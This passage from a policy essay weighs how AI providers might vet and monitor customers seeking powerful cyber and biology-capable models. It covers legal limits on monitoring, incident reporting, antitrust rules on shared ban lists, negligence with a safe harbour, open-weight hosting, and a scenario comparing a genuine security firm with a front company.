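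The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, supports giving defenders privileged access. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that developers decide how tightly to restrict a model by looking at its hacking ability and at each defender's role and maturity. But IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* warns that a select group of users becomes a valuable target. Suppose 200 organisations have access and each has an independent 1 percent chance a year of losing a login to a thief. The chance that at least one does is

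1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent.

So even if every approved customer is honest, the provider still has to watch how they use the model.

### Can the law make providers look?

A duty to act on red flags could catch straw buyers after they have passed an identity check. But a US law that ordered providers to search every conversation might be unconstitutional. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, explains that the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find, and appeals courts have upheld this requirement because companies remain free not to look. If Congress ordered AI providers to look, courts might treat their searches as government searches.

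A duty only to report avoids this problem, but a company can escape the duty by not monitoring. Requiring companies to keep records is a possible middle course. The Supreme Court upheld record-keeping rules for banks in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. Conversations with a chatbot are more intimate than bank records, so courts may demand stronger safeguards. De Mello Barreto suggests scanning only for signs of catastrophic misuse, deleting data on a schedule and barring police from using it for any other purpose. Congress could also offer companies protection from lawsuits if they monitor, instead of requiring them to do so.

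The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill already before Congress, would require developers of models chosen by the Commerce Department to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. That deadline may suit a regulator, but it is too long for warning a hospital under attack, which needs to know within minutes.

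Much also depends on what counts as reportable. The EU's AI Act already makes providers of the most capable models report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that this duty depends on one disputed definition and that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages. But if the definition were too broad, providers that feared a fine would send the agency thousands of useless reports, as banks do.

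### What companies may share about banned customers

Feldman and colleagues want providers to share lists of banned users, so that someone banned by one company can't simply move to another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already exchange information about distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). But Toner reports in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) having heard privately that the companies' lawyers advise limiting this cooperation for fear of antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude.

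Under antitrust law, companies are much safer sharing facts than agreeing on what to do about them. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information about buyers to prevent fraud. If OpenAI tells Google that certain accounts share a payment card, and Google makes its own decision, their position is similar to the cement makers'. If they agree that neither will serve anyone on a joint list, a court could treat the agreement as a boycott.

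*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that courts would probably uphold most safety cooperation, but that legal uncertainty alone may deter it. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act keeps courts from automatically condemning joint research under antitrust law, and offers a way to limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. It could cover joint work on detecting distillation, but probably not a joint ban, because it excludes agreements that restrict how a member distributes its product.

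The government has sent mixed signals about cooperation between competitors. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on new guidance on the subject. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, responded by asking for an explicit safe harbour for cooperation on AI safety and security. In April the department's acting antitrust chief cautioned companies about sharing information, as Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports. Since July companies have again been able to ask the department for an opinion before they act, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Return of the DOJ Antitrust Division's Business Review Letters* (2026). The AI companies could submit a plan for a shared list and get an answer without waiting for Congress.

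Mistakes are the bigger worry for users, because one company's error could shut a person out everywhere. Anthropic reversed about 42,000 of its bans in the first half of 2026, and on a shared list each of those would have followed the person to other providers. One model is ChexSystems, a company through which American banks share records of mishandled accounts. Customers have a legal right to see their file and dispute errors. European data protection law would generally give people on an AI ban list similar rights. An industry centre like the one *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes could run the list, handle corrections and delete old entries.

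### Negligence and the safe harbour

Lawmakers could let providers choose their own checks and hold them liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want a "duty of care" for AI companies and that their draft would also override state AI laws. A House Democrat has proposed a bill to make it easier for victims to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

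American judges sometimes explain negligence with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge. A company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a $200 review of a customer halves the risk of a $10 million attack. If 1 in 10,000 customers who want hacking tools would carry out such an attack, the review prevents an expected

½ × 1/10,000 × $10,000,000 = $500

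of harm per customer, so skipping it would be careless. If the figure for ordinary chatbot users is 1 in a million, the same review prevents $5 of harm, and the provider can reasonably leave it out. Negligence law therefore sets its own threshold, which shifts as models become more dangerous.

In practice nobody knows these probabilities, and a court would estimate them years later. Few victims could trace an attack to a model, so lawsuits against providers would be rare and unpredictable. That is why a safe harbour appeals to providers.

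Someone then has to write the list of precautions. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop minimum standards for access controls and detection, mainly to help smaller providers, cloud platforms and aggregators. Congress could protect companies that meet them. But companies might follow the standards mechanically without considering risk, like the banks that asked risky and safe customers for the same documents.

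A safe harbour would resist this better if providers had to keep passing undercover tests instead of just showing a written policy. A provider should also lose its protection if it ignores an obvious red flag, even if its paperwork is complete. Both conditions bring back some of the uncertainty the safe harbour was meant to remove, but a company certain of protection has little reason to look further.

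### The case for no duty

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues that nobody can stop sophisticated users from misusing models, so policy should focus on limiting the damage. Open-weight models are beyond any provider's control, and misuse of closed ones is hard to spot among so many other queries. Rescorla cites a report that OpenAI handled more than 2 billion queries a day in 2025. The 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot would be less than 0.2 percent of that daily volume.

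The argument is particularly strong in biology. A designed virus is harmless until someone makes it, so a legal duty on DNA suppliers would catch dangerous orders whichever model the customer had used. Nearly every supplier in the undercover test shipped the DNA, so suppliers' screening could be much better. Feldman and colleagues reply that customers could have DNA made abroad, and propose screening both the design and the order.

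Repaired software likewise protects a hospital against attackers, whichever AI model they use, if any. But repairs take time. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that attackers will exploit flaws faster than defenders can fix them if defenders keep working at human speed. Restricting access to a model for a few months could let defenders use it before attackers do.

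Opponents also worry that a new duty would draw effort away from more important work. Toner warns that rules aimed only at distillation could hurt American companies or take staff away from detecting Chinese cyberattacks. This is a valid concern within an AI company, where the same team may do both jobs. It matters less for national policy, because software makers and hospitals pay for most repairs, while AI providers would pay for customer checks.

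### Companies that host open-weight models

If only developers of closed models had to check customers, a blocked customer could go to a company that hosts an open-weight model. Hosts that run the model themselves and sell access through an API can see accounts and prompts much as Anthropic can, so there is little reason to exempt them when the model is above the capability threshold. An exemption would also give them a commercial advantage over providers that check.

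Other companies rent out bare servers and normally can't see what their customers run. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would have required them to verify foreign customers' identities, but not to monitor what those customers did with a model.

Renting bare servers is affordable. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80, so the model needs at least 13 chips, or in practice two servers with eight each. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, they cost

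16 × 24 × $3 = $1,152 a day.

Extending the duty to companies that host open-weight models through an API would mainly stop casual misuse. A gang that expects a large ransom could easily pay to run a model itself, but a bored teenager probably couldn't. The duty would also burden people who chose an open-weight model for privacy, which is another reason to limit it to models above the threshold.

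### A small firm asks for an unrestricted cyber model

Suppose a four-person firm in Lisbon that tests hospitals' software asks a provider for a cyber model without the usual refusals. A front company with a genuine registration and a recruited director makes the same request.

Under a universal identity check, both directors show a passport, take a selfie and pass within minutes. If that were the only requirement, both companies would get the model. After an attack, police would have the recruited director's name, but the director may not know who was paying.

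Under vetted access, the provider asks for past clients and a sponsor. The Lisbon firm names two hospitals as clients, and a larger security company vouches for it. The process takes perhaps three weeks, and the firm would have failed it in its first year, before it had clients. The front company can invent clients, so the provider has to look up each client's number itself and call. If the front company hires a real consultant with a good record, it may still get access.

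Under negligence with a safe harbour, a provider is protected if it follows the official list of precautions. A sensible list would let the model attack a live system only with the owner's permission, which the owner could prove by placing a code from the provider on its website. The Lisbon firm's client adds the code, and the firm starts work the next day. The front company can't put a code on a bank's website, so the provider blocks the attack. If the company keeps trying and the provider does nothing about it, the provider loses its protection.

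The code doesn't help when a customer looks for flaws in widely used software, because anyone can install a copy on their own machine and test it without asking permission. The Lisbon firm would report a flaw to the software's maker, while the front company would keep it for an attack. Both would send the provider much the same requests, so the provider would again have to rely on what it knew about the customer.
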